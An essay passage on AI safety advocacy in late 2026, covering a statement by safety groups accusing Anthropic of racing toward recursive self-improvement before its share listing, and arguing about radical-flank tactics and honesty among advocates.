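By November 2026 many AI safety advocates no longer treated Anthropic as a moderate ally. On 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The center had also arranged the 2023 extinction statement, which Amodei signed. The new statement accuses Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. It concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" and urges people to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

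Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the organisers' three main charges:

- Anthropic warns the public about recursive self-improvement but presents it to investors as a core advantage.
- In February 2026 it dropped its promises to pause unilaterally.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Soares, the heads of ControlAI and PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long doubted that AI will wipe out humanity, also signed.

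The organisers could assemble such a coalition partly because they were blunt about Anthropic but not about the risk. *The MisAnthropic Statement* warns that AI could "concentrate power and escape human control", but it doesn't mention extinction or give a probability. Soares could sign it without concealing what he expects, because he says that explicitly elsewhere. Anthropic's share prospectus was blunter, warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", though companies have legal reasons to list everything that could go wrong.

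Nolan (2026) reported on the split in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, ten days after the statement came out. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic had tried to start "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. The spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision, but this general defence didn't address the weakened promises or the lobbying. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get everyone killed.

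Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day, up from an initial $1.5 trillion. Its value later fell towards $1 trillion, but new shares can fall for many reasons.

A radical flank can make a group look moderate only if the audience thinks both belong to the same movement. Officials who read the statement may now see Anthropic as just another AI company, and if so, MIRI's bluntness will no longer make Anthropic look moderate. But the break could help other advocates. Critics often suspect that people who talk about extinction are advertising AI, and it is hard to accuse someone of that when they publicly denounce the leading company just before its share sale.

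### Dividing the work honestly

Blunt and cautious advocates can divide the work honestly if each says what they believe. Luke Muehlhauser already does something like this when he encourages people more pessimistic than he is to argue their case loudly. An official who hears from both learns what each thinks.

The arrangement becomes dishonest if anyone states a risk they don't believe. Suppose two advocates both believe the risk is 50%, and they agree that one will say 90% so that the other's 10% sounds reasonable. An official who averages the two gets 50%, which is what they both believe. But he will also think that experts disagree wildly, when these two agree. If he finds out, he will have good reason not to trust either of them again.

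Simpson and colleagues suggest that moderates might gain by "strategically deploying and calling attention to radical flanks". This is honest if the difference is real. A lobbyist can say, "MIRI wants a worldwide halt. I don't think we need one, and I'm only asking for safety tests." If she privately wants a halt too, she could say, "I'd also like a halt, but today I'm asking for safety tests." This is still honest, but she loses much of the benefit of the contrast. In 2024 MIRI claimed that many people at more cautious groups wanted a halt too but didn't admit it.

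MIRI has to meet the same standard. It can ask for a worldwide halt because it wants one, but not as an opening bid for something smaller.

Advocates also need to be free to criticise one another. If they agree to keep their disagreements private, an official may mistake their silence for agreement and give their shared advice too much weight. But they should describe each other's views accurately, and Bensinger admitted that he had been sloppy about this.
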